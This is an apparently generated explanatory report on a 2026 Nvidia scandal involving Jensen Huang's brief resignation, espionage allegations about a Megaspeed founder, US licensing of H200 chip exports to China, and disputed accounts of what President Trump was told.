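# The Trump administration's position on AI chip export controls during the Nvidia scandal and Trump's November 2026 China trip

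## The scandal, the people and the export rules

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, lost his job for eleven days over a scandal in the fall of 2026. Companies use Nvidia's processors to train and run large AI models, and the US government restricts which processors can be exported to China. News reports said that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was working for the Chinese government, and US authorities suspected her former company of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In the same weeks, President Donald Trump's administration stood by its policy of licensing one Nvidia chip for sale to China, delayed and then issued new restrictions, and prepared for Trump's meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on November 19.

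Timing alone can't show whether the scandal changed the administration's position on selling AI chips to China. The administration had begun loosening the rules in 2025, well before most people had heard of any affair, and many officials and members of Congress already wanted the loosening reversed. Tatlow (2026), in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*, even argued that the main issue had always been soft export controls rather than the affairs.

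### Why the US controls AI chips

An export control is a rule that bans sending certain goods or technology abroad or requires a government license to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules, grants or refuses licenses, and investigates violations. Its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips date from 2022. The rationale is that training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, few companies can make good ones, and the resulting models have military and intelligence uses. Chips are also easier to restrict than software or ideas because they have to be physically shipped.

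BIS sorts chips largely by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A data center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license for China. Nvidia's older H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score near 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion, for a score near 36,000, and it also moves data to and from memory about two-thirds faster.

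Both chips are far above the export-control threshold, and the practical difference between them is how BIS treats a license application. An exporter should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review means officials judge each application on its merits. The administration agreed to license the H200 for China under case-by-case review, but Blackwell chips remained off limits.

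Huang played a large part in the loosening. Tatlow writes that Huang and other Nvidia executives aggressively lobbied Trump and others in Washington to soften or drop Biden-era controls. According to ABC News' *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026), Huang persuaded the president in January 2026 to clear the way for sales of advanced chips to China. Tatlow says people in the national security establishment were irate because they believed China was not supposed to get advanced American chips at all.

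### Three routes to computing power

A Chinese company can use the computing power of these chips without buying them under a license, and the argument over export policy gets confusing when people fail to distinguish between the alternatives.

Chinese buyers can obtain chips openly through licensed purchases. The exporter names the buyer, the U.S. government reviews the application and can attach conditions, and officials know roughly which chips went where. A license does not guarantee delivery, because Beijing can also block the chips. According to Tatlow, hundreds of thousands of chips are sitting in Hong Kong, unable to enter the mainland, and the Communist Party does not want to depend on foreign suppliers.

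Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a buyer or country that was not allowed to receive it. A company in Southeast Asia might order servers lawfully and then send them to China, or sell them to someone who does. The paperwork for the original sale can be in order, so the violation is discovered only if somebody later checks whether the machines are still where the buyer said they would be.

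With remote access, a Chinese company rents time on servers in another country and sends and receives data over the internet, so no chip crosses a border. Rules written for shipments of goods cover this poorly, and a company can in principle rent a Blackwell chip that it could not buy. The Commerce Department aimed its mid-November 2026 measure, the November rule, at this practice.

The routes partly substitute for one another, so pressure on one can push demand toward the others. The administration's position can also differ from route to route. An official who wants to restrict rentals may be happy to sell H200s, and a crackdown on smuggling is compatible with almost any view of licensed trade.

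### The people

Taipei native Jensen Huang, 63, founded Nvidia with two other engineers in 1993 and had led it for 33 years when the scandal broke. He is close to Trump and has advised him on AI, ABC News reports. Huang joined Trump's state visit to China in May 2026 at the last minute (Cameron, 2026, *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims?*), and in September he attended the White House state dinner for Xi. Trump personally owns Nvidia shares.

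Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, is a Chinese citizen and former television reporter. She helped found Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, and led it for some months in 2023. Megaspeed's assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion a year later, according to Tatlow, who cites Singaporean company records reported by the *South China Morning Post*. Investigators are mostly interested in the company's purchases. *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had Third Affair; Nvidia Exit Caps Week of Scandal* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the research group C4ADS counted $4.6 billion of Nvidia processors bought from 2023 to 2025. *The New York Times* put the figure above $4.8 billion since June 2024.

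Megaspeed's business is relevant to both routes that avoid a license for China. *This billionaire CEO just admitted to cheating on his wife* (Delaney, 2026), citing the *Sydney Morning Herald*, reports that Megaspeed provides cloud computing to Chinese firms such as the e-commerce company Alibaba. If the chips stay in Southeast Asia, these customers are using them through remote access. C4ADS alleges that some of the chips went on to China, which would be diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

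The government official with the most direct authority is Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains BIS. His under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, runs the bureau. According to Tatlow, the 2025 relaxation took place under the two men.

The State Department, led by Marco Rubio, reviews export license applications alongside Commerce. Rubio also reportedly oversaw a classified memo on Alice Huang that circulated before the May trip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has no licensing power but has led trade talks with Beijing. On November 15 he called for a "dramatic shake-up" of Nvidia's leadership, according to *Trump Open to Nvidia's Huang Return, Doubts China 'Spy'* (Mollman, 2026). Kevin Hassett directs the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. On November 29 he pledged to tighten the export controls.

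### From the first reports to the reinstatement

The espionage claim reached the press on Thursday, October 29, in a *New York Times* article, according to ABC News, which covered Nvidia's denial the next day. The New Indian Express' *An alleged affair with Chinese spy?* (2026), published on Monday, November 9, dated the first media reports to "last week", which is too late.

Singaporean authorities had already investigated Megaspeed in 2025, questioned Alice Huang and seized her passport. Hanson writes that they did not find a crime but suspected her of giving "inaccurate information" about her role and barred her from returning. In May 2026 the short-selling firm Culper Research, which profits when the shares it criticizes fall, had publicly described Jensen Huang's relationship with her as "uncomfortably close".

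Nvidia initially said that nothing unusual had happened. The company told ABC News that its chief executive talks with thousands of customers' executives every year and that his dealings with Alice Huang were part of the job.

That position lasted ten days. On Sunday, November 8, Huang wrote in an email to staff, "I was unfaithful to my wife," but did not say with whom. Nvidia published the email as *A Message to Our Company*. The same day, its board expressed confidence in his leadership and opened an independent investigation into the reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Two days later, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm to conduct it.

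Huang lost his job, at least for the moment, over a different relationship. On Wednesday, November 11, the *Times* reported an affair with an Nvidia executive who reported directly to him. The board accepted his resignation that night, according to a regulatory filing that Hanson cites, and Nvidia announced it on Thursday morning, November 12. This is why EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Colette Kress Interim CEO After Huang Resigns* (2026) gives November 11 as the effective date, while most accounts use November 12. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim CEO, and Harvey Jones, a longtime director, became the board's chair. Later on Thursday, Reuters reported a relationship with a second employee.

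Huang's absence was short. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within days his allies in Silicon Valley were campaigning for his return, although Jones said the board did not intend to bring him back. On Sunday, November 22, Trump wrote on his social network that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang. The board did so unanimously the next day.

Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with Huang's candor and, based on input from "senior levels" of the US government, were confident that his return posed no national security risk. It is hard to know how reliable the government's assurance was, because Trump had publicly asked for Huang's return the day before and the board's own investigation was still running. The board also announced a new committee of independent directors on national security and export controls, and a search for a chief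 compliance officer.

Trump welcomed Huang's reinstatement. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its compliance with the export rules.

### Allegations, admissions and denials

The central allegation comes from unnamed US officials. According to Mollman's summary, the *Times* reported that US intelligence had determined that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, recruited Alice Huang to gather information about Jensen Huang and potentially to influence Nvidia's stance on selling advanced chips to China. This allegation ties the scandal to export policy and connects what would otherwise be separate stories about a chief executive's marriage and a suspicious customer.

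Several sources told CNN on November 12 that the intelligence gathered so far did not prove she was spying, and that government officials disagreed about the evidence that she had been recruited. One person familiar with the investigation told the network that intercepted communications suggested someone with close access to Huang and Nvidia was the source of information that had reached Chinese intelligence. Hanson reports both accounts, which are compatible because a leak from someone close to Huang would not by itself identify who leaked.

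Huang has admitted to infidelity, a much narrower admission than many headlines implied. As of November 13, Tatlow noted, he had not admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, and the Associated Press (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, could not independently confirm reports of one. Plenty of coverage, some of it by the same outlets, still treats that relationship as established. On the spying claim, the only denial is secondhand. Trump told reporters on November 9 that Huang said he "had absolutely no idea" that the person in question was a spy.

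China rejects the espionage claim. Its foreign ministry dismissed the first report on October 30, and on November 9 the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the "so-called Chinese spy allegation is groundless", according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). By November 12 the ministry was also urging Washington not to use the allegations to defend its technology limits, as EconoTimes' *China Tells U.S. Not to Use Nvidia Spy Allegations* (2026) reports. A government would deny running an agent whether or not it had one, so the denial adds little evidence either way.

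The smuggling allegation is a separate matter, and could be true even if Alice Huang never worked for anyone but Megaspeed. According to Cameron, Nvidia denies ever having found signs that anyone smuggled its chips to China, and says its review of Megaspeed turned up no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed said on November 12 that it took its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously" and was ready to cooperate with American investigators.

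On November 8, the day it opened its inquiry, Nvidia's board said it saw no grounds for thinking anyone had compromised the company's secrets or the country's security. That was more a starting assumption than a finding, but nobody has publicly produced anything that contradicts it. As of November 16, according to Mollman, there was no public evidence that Jensen Huang had knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, or that Alice Huang had swayed the company's decisions or American export rules. Jensen Huang's lobbying for looser controls is not such evidence, because Nvidia stood to earn billions from China and any chief executive in his position had an obvious reason to ask for the same thing. Even Culper, which had a strong incentive to draw the connection, stopped short of concluding that the relationship was critical to his views on export restrictions.

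## Licensed sales of H200 chips to China

The chip policy that Jensen Huang had lobbied for was already nine months old when the first reports about Alice Huang appeared in late October 2026. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the US would allow sales to China of the H200 and a comparable chip, the MI325X from Nvidia's competitor AMD, in exchange for a 25% fee. BIS wrote the policy into its regulations the following month, so accounts of the decision date it to either December or January.

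### What an exporter has to do

The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips that were already on sale in the US and have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within these limits, and the B200 far exceeds them.

The exporter, in practice Nvidia or AMD, applies for the license, and the chips have to be shipped from the United States. This requirement is odd for the H200, which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. But as the law firm Covington (2026) points out, exports from abroad, re-exports and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. So do exports to Chinese companies' foreign data centers. On paper, a license to ship H200s to Alibaba is therefore more likely to be approved for Hangzhou than for Malaysia.

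The exporter files the application through BIS's online system and has to certify several things, with supporting data:

- **Supply:** The sale won't delay any American order for the company's advanced chips, and making chips for China won't take factory capacity away from chips for US customers.
- **Volume:** Exports to China and Macau will total no more than 50% of what the company has shipped to US customers, measured in processing performance.
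- **Use:** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and nobody barred on those grounds will get remote access to them.
- **Security:** The buyer has described how it screens its own customers and physically protects the chips. If it rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The volume cap is calculated separately for each product, from its launch onward. If American customers had bought two million H200s, for example, Nvidia could send one million to China. The rule also requires a Chinese cloud company to get permission from BIS before giving an undisclosed user the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model trained on the chips.

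BIS and the other reviewing agencies then decide. An application that meets the conditions no longer faces a presumption of denial, but officials can still refuse it or approve fewer chips.

Before an approved shipment leaves the US, an independent laboratory must check that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows. The lab must be headquartered in the US, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a sample from each batch.

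I would expect this part of the process to work fairly well, since a chip's performance is easy to measure.

Finding out who will use the chip is much harder, and for this officials rely mostly on information the exporter collects from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant details by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule sets no schedule for inspections in China.

### How the government collects the 25%

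The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration collects the money as an import duty. Trump imposed a 25% duty on a narrow category of advanced chips in his January 14 proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). He exempted chips for American data centers, research, repairs, startups and most other domestic uses.

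The tariff's remaining target is chips that pass through the US on their way elsewhere. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff on certain advanced* explains that the duty covers two narrow bands of performance, which appear to match the H200 and the MI325X. The chips have to enter the US for the laboratory test, and their entry triggers the duty. The proclamation rules out drawback, a refund that importers can often claim for duty paid on goods they later re-export.

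Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. If customs officials valued those chips at their sale price, the duty would be about $600 million.

### What the government approved

Export license records are normally confidential. On November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records for these chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history.

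BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications as of May 11, 2026, according to the Associated Press report in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The companies had requested more than 3.4 million, so BIS approved about 26%. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026, so all of them came months before the scandal.

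EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down the largest named buyers, counting subsidiaries with their parents:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
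| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Remaining approvals | | | 307,868 |
| **All approvals** | | | **879,868** |

The number 75,000 appears seven times, so it seems to be the limit on what one supplier could sell to one customer. If so, Tencent and ByteDance each got twice that limit by buying from both suppliers.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or about 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny".

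However, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The January rule also uses the Commerce Department's own definition of a military end user, so a company on the Pentagon's list can still qualify for a license. That may be a flaw in the rule, but it doesn't show that officials ignored it.

Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon drew the opposite conclusion from the same records, telling CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four and wasn't approving everything "willy nilly". The low approval rate is decent evidence that BIS limited volumes but much weaker evidence that it vetted the buyers, because a uniform ceiling of 75,000 chips would produce a low rate even if nobody had looked closely at the customers. Companies that expect a cut also have a reason to request more chips than they need, which would lower the rate further.

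Two firms named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, raise the most serious doubts about vetting. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called them suspected "smuggling fronts" and said that both were fake companies. *The New York Times* had reported that they had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither firm answered CNBC's requests for comment, and Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales to them, only what it would mean "if" it had. Still, the committee said that all 21 Nvidia and AMD applications rated the risk of diversion as "low", a rating that is hard to believe for all of them.

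BIS defended its record by pointing to the extra security requirements in the January rule and to consultation among several agencies. Nvidia said its shipments were legal and that the reviews had taken more than half a year and come with strict conditions. AMD said it complies with US export laws.

### From approval to delivery

The BIS tables list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", although McGuire spoke of companies that "received" the chips. After approval, the buyer still has to place an order, and the chips have to get through the American laboratory, customs and Beijing's import controls.

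Deliveries started slowly. In August, The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that the first licensed H200s had made up less than 1% of $89 billion in quarterly data center revenue, or under $890 million. The following quarter's $2.4 billion was still about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia announced in November.

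Many of the chips that left the US apparently never reached mainland China. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment in early November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, but it had let in some chips, and several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

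The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. At least 300,000 of the chips that BIS had approved by May were AMD's, which leaves fewer than 580,000 for Nvidia. Nvidia's licensed sales through October 25 were less than $3.3 billion, or about $5,500 per chip in the reported stockpile. A year earlier, mainland sellers were already asking several times that much per chip for H200 servers. BIS may have approved more licenses after May, Nvidia may not have booked revenue for all the chips, or the two sources may have overestimated the number. The revenue figures are a more reliable measure of how much Nvidia sold.

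### The case for selling

Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The strategic argument for the sales came largely from Jensen Huang. According to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, he convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling less powerful chips helps national security because it keeps China dependent on the US and prevents it from developing its own alternatives. Chinese chip designers need customers who will pay for their next generation of products and write software for their hardware, and companies that can buy H200s have less reason to do either. Technopolis News' *Nvidia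 halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. Reuters reported that Chinese alternatives could not yet match the H200's capabilities. It also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined sticker price of over $35 billion.

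The argument overlooks the Chinese government's role in deciding which chips companies buy. When BIS posted the rule, David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in total. For inference, or running finished models, they wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors.

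This arrangement badly undercuts the case for selling. China gets H200s for the work where it most needs them, and Chinese chip designers keep a protected market to grow in. Sales this small can't have slowed them much, though they might have grown faster without any competition from the H200.

### The case against selling

Opponents argue that every H200 adds to the computing power of a rival, including that of companies the Pentagon ties to China's military. The evidence on supply mostly supports them. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers don't pay that much more for chips they can easily replace, so additional H200s would probably expand what Chinese companies can do.

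The approved quantity was also large. By peak processing performance alone, 879,868 H200s would equal about 385,000 of the B200s that the US refuses to sell to China, and somewhat more if the AMD chips are counted at their higher rating. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That is fair as a description of Nvidia's revenue, but it understates how much the chips matter to a country that is short of them.

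So far, the harm has been much smaller than expected from the approvals, because Beijing has kept most of the chips out. China has gained less computing power than opponents of the sales feared, and its dependence on Nvidia has grown less than supporters promised. But Beijing can admit the chips in Hong Kong whenever it decides it needs them, and the US has little control over chips it has already licensed and exported.

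The military objection is harder to test. The January rule forbids military use, but Alibaba and Tencent run large commercial clouds, and an American exporter has few ways to check what happens on servers in China. No published license record shows the Chinese military using a licensed H200.

### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On November 17, five days after Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, Kress told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data center products, which include the H200. Its sales forecast included none of them. Kress didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. An Nvidia spokesperson later said only that shipments had stopped despite the earlier approvals.

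Beijing's import limits are the most likely reason. They began well before the scandal, and Nvidia has little to gain from adding to a stockpile that its customers can't collect. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorized imports. The forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's August forecast also assumed no data center revenue from China, but the company then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there.

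The scandal may have contributed to the halt. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). With Congress and the press examining every sale to China, a business that made up 2% of data center revenue might not have seemed worth defending. But Nvidia has not said when the last shipment left, so the halt could predate the first reports about Alice Huang on October 29.

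There is no sign that the administration ordered the halt. BIS had not announced that it was withdrawing the licenses, the January rule remained in force, and Bessent said three days after Kress's announcement that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. AMD, which held licenses for at least 300,000 chips, had not announced a halt.

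## What Trump was told about Huang, and Senator Kennedy's remark

Trump announced the H200 sales on December 8, 2025. About two months earlier, according to *The New York Times*, US officials had told him that Jensen Huang, who was lobbying for looser controls, was in a relationship with a woman they suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly raised it with Trump again in May 2026, on the way to Beijing, but Trump says he didn't hear about it then.

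Officials could have told Trump they suspected Alice Huang of spying even if she was not a spy. Much of the evidence against the spying claim is therefore compatible with the reports that Trump heard it.

### The October 2025 briefing

On October 29, the day the story broke, Esposito (2026) wrote in *Trump's Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot* that Trump had not told Huang what intelligence officials had uncovered. According to Mesa (2026), in *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized*, the *Times* reported that officials had briefed Trump about a year earlier and that no action followed. Public Trust Tracker's timeline of the Megaspeed case, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, dates the briefing to October 2025, citing unnamed sources.

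The *Times* appears to be the only outlet with its own sources for this briefing, and no official has confirmed it on the record. The briefing is therefore the most weakly supported part of the account of what Trump knew, but it matters most for export policy because it would mean he was warned before the H200 decision.

Even if the briefing happened, Trump's inaction might not have been reckless. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who now heads the Jamestown Foundation, told Mesa that an intelligence lead takes time to become "really actionable". Intelligence agencies had reportedly been monitoring Alice Huang's communications for at least a year by November 2026, so in October 2025 they may have been near the start of that monitoring. It's harder to explain why such a warning wouldn't have made Trump more cautious about Huang's advice on China.

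Democrats have suggested that Nvidia's donation to Trump's White House ballroom project explains his handling of the intelligence. Nvidia became a contributor in October 2025, and documents that *The Washington Post* published a year later put its commitment at $25 million. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer made the link on November 10 and called for an investigation. But Mesa points out that the reporting doesn't establish whether the briefing came before the contribution, or whether the money influenced any decision. Trump had also publicly given reasons for favoring chip sales to China.

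### The Rubio memo

Rubio is both secretary of state and Trump's national security adviser. In the spring of 2026 he oversaw the drafting of a highly classified memo about Huang, the *Times* reported on November 8, citing "multiple people briefed on the matter". Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO's Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026) quotes the opening of the *Times* article, which describes a warning to "top Trump administration officials" that Huang was close to a Chinese spy. The officials did not respond, according to Raw Story's *Trump officials brushed off Rubio's warning about Nvidia CEO's ties* (2026).

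Caputo and Curi reported in Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was among the memo's recipients, according to multiple people, and that the memo drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and the smuggling investigation into Megaspeed. The Commerce Department didn't comment. On November 30, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Rubio had commissioned the memo after months of frustration over Chinese firms' access to Nvidia's advanced chips. Political Wire's *Rubio Lit the Match On the Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026) quotes the *Journal* as saying he had decided that Trump "needed to know".

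The government hasn't released the memo or confirmed that it exists. Cameron reports that Rubio has declined to comment, and Ewall-Wice (2026) reports in *Rubio Awkwardly Cornered on Trump Ignoring His Warning on Sex-Mad CEO* that on November 23 he avoided a question about Trump ignoring his warning. The memo very likely exists, though, given how many people have described it to different reporters.

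It is much less clear that Trump read the memo. The *Times* described the recipients as a small group of senior officials. It later wrote that Trump had heard about the relationship at least twice, apparently counting the October briefing and a conversation with Rubio on the plane. The memo is better evidence of what his cabinet knew than of what Trump knew.

How well the memo represented the intelligence is also in serious dispute. On November 13, *The Washington Post*, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Rubio had written a new brief from a CIA report, "recasting the agency's reporting in his own more assertive terms". *Rubio Rewrote Intelligence About Jensen Huang's Affair* (Anzalone, 2026) states this as fact in its first sentence and mentions the source only in the next paragraph. *Newsweek Reports White House Rift Over China Tech* (Newsroom America, 2026) carries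 a stronger version, in which Rubio knew the memo would leak.

The journalist Ken Klippenstein rejects the claim that Alice Huang was a spy. His unnamed sources say US intelligence never concluded that she was, and he accuses Rubio of exaggerating preliminary findings (Klippenstein (2026), in *Jensen Huang Spy Story Is a Hoax*). He adds that no national security official, including the heads of the CIA and FBI, has publicly called her a spy. His sources contradict those of the *Times*, and outsiders can't tell which group is better informed.

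But the critics' claim that Rubio exaggerated the intelligence in his memo helps confirm that he circulated a warning. If he did exaggerate it, dismissing the memo would be a much smaller mistake by Trump, or perhaps not a mistake at all.

The memo probably had little effect on the chip licenses that the House committee later disclosed. BIS had approved them all by May 11, the day before the China trip began. Caputo and Curi note that some approvals came before the warning, since Nvidia disclosed an H200 license in February. Others could have come while the memo was circulating, and Lutnick's department hasn't said whether it considered the warning.

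### The conversation on Air Force One

Jensen Huang wasn't on the original list of executives for Trump's May 12–15 trip. The *Times* said it was unclear whether the memo had anything to do with this. After the press noticed that Huang was missing, Trump invited him to board Air Force One at a refueling stop in Alaska.

Citing people with knowledge of the matter and an unnamed US official, the *Times* reported on November 10 that Rubio had approached Trump with the intelligence about Huang before Huang arrived. Sellers (2026) retells this account in *The Spy, the Chipmaker, and the President*. Trump still took Huang to Beijing. Rubio was incensed to learn that Trump had brushed aside his warnings, according to Forster (2026) in *Rubio's Fury Behind Closed Doors Exposed After Trump Defied Him*.

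The White House disputed the *Times* report, according to Raw Story's *Trump's denial about Chinese spy derailed by new Air Force One detail* (2026). Public Trust Tracker says CNN reported the same account from one source.

Many outlets repeated the story, which makes it look better supported than it is. Cameron, for example, attributes the warning on the plane to Axios, but the Axios article by Caputo and Curi credits the *Times*, so the three reports amount to one confirmation. The independent evidence consists of the *Times*'s sources and CNN's single source, who could be one of the same people.

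| Reported event | Original reporting | Sources | On-the-record response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing of Trump, October 2025 | *The New York Times* | Unnamed | No confirmation; Trump says he learned "not too long ago" |
| Memo to senior officials, spring 2026 | *The New York Times*; further details from Axios, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* | Unnamed; several people for the *Times* and Axios, one for the *Post*'s claim of rewriting | No confirmation; Rubio and Commerce declined to comment; Trump says "it could have been mentioned" |
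| Rubio's warning to Trump on the flight, May 2026 | *The New York Times*; CNN | Several unnamed people for the *Times*, one for CNN | No confirmation; Trump denies hearing about it then, and the White House disputes the report |

### What Trump has denied

On Sunday, November 8, a reporter asked Trump whether he wished he had acted sooner on the intelligence. He said "I don't think so" and called Huang an "honorable guy". In these first answers, he did not deny having received the intelligence. That is only a weak hint that he had, since politicians often answer a question without accepting everything it assumes.

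At a press conference the next day, Trump said he was "amazed" by the revelations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's ties to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in the spotlight* (2026). Asked when he was first informed, he said it was "not too long ago", though he also spoke of hearing and reading about the matter for a while. Asked whether he knew about the allegations during the May trip, he replied, "No, I didn't hear about it then." When a reporter asked if he had seen an intelligence memo about Alice Huang, Trump said he would check with the intelligence people. "It could have been mentioned," he added, but "it didn't make much of an impact on me."

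The answer about May is hard to reconcile with the reported conversation with Rubio unless Trump forgot it. The *Times* wrote the following day that its account "contradicts the president's assertion on Monday".

Whether the same answer contradicts the October 2025 briefing depends on how literally one takes it. "I didn't hear about it then" could mean only that nobody told Trump during the trip. But the reporter had asked what he knew, and if he had been briefed in October, he would still have known in May. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump knew about China spying on Nvidia before Beijing trip* quotes him as saying "I hadn't heard about it then", which would rule out the earlier briefing more clearly, but Mesa and Raw Story both have "didn't".

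The phrase "not too long ago" is also hard to reconcile with a briefing 13 months earlier, but it is too vague to be a firm denial. None of the November 9 answers contradicts the reports about the memo, because Trump allowed that someone might have mentioned it and made no claim about what Rubio sent to other officials.

On November 16, Trump said, "I haven't heard that." If he meant that officials had never warned him, this would contradict both the October briefing and the conversation on the plane, and it would be hard to reconcile with his statement a week earlier that he had been hearing about the matter for some time. But by then Trump doubted that Alice Huang was a spy at all, and he could have heard about the relationship without hearing proof of espionage. If that is what he meant, his denial is consistent with most of the reporting. Neither reading bears on whether the memo existed.

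Everyone may be sincere, since the reports are about what officials told Trump and his answers are about what he remembers. He might have forgotten a short warning from Rubio, just before a summit, about a friend's private life. Trump's comment that the memo "didn't make much of an impact" fits this explanation fairly well.

Trump's later treatment of Huang doesn't show whether he had heard the allegation. He invited Huang to the state dinner for Xi in September and presented him with the National Medal of Science on October 8, three weeks before the first *Times* article. He would have done the same whether he knew nothing or had heard the allegation and didn't believe it.

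Trump probably received at least one warning. Rubio thought the matter serious enough for a classified memo, and it would be odd for him to say nothing when Huang was about to board the president's plane. Trump's concession that he might have heard something also weakens his flat denial. The evidence for the October 2025 briefing is weaker, so claims that he approved the H200 sales despite a warning should be treated with more caution than they usually are.

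### Kennedy's "a lot of truth"

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was one of the first prominent Republicans to give the reports about Trump some credence. On November 12, the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, he discussed them with Kasie Hunt on her CNN program, *The Arena*. Kennedy said that he didn't know whether the allegations were true and that Trump had denied them. But he inferred that there was "a lot of truth" in the reporting because it was detailed and people weren't denying it.

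Kennedy inferred this from news coverage, as anyone could have, so his remark does not add another witness.

Kennedy's premise about denials was also wrong for the most important claim. Trump had denied knowing about the relationship in May, as Kennedy had just acknowledged, and the White House had disputed the report about the plane two days before the interview. His premise was better supported for the memo, which nobody had publicly denied.

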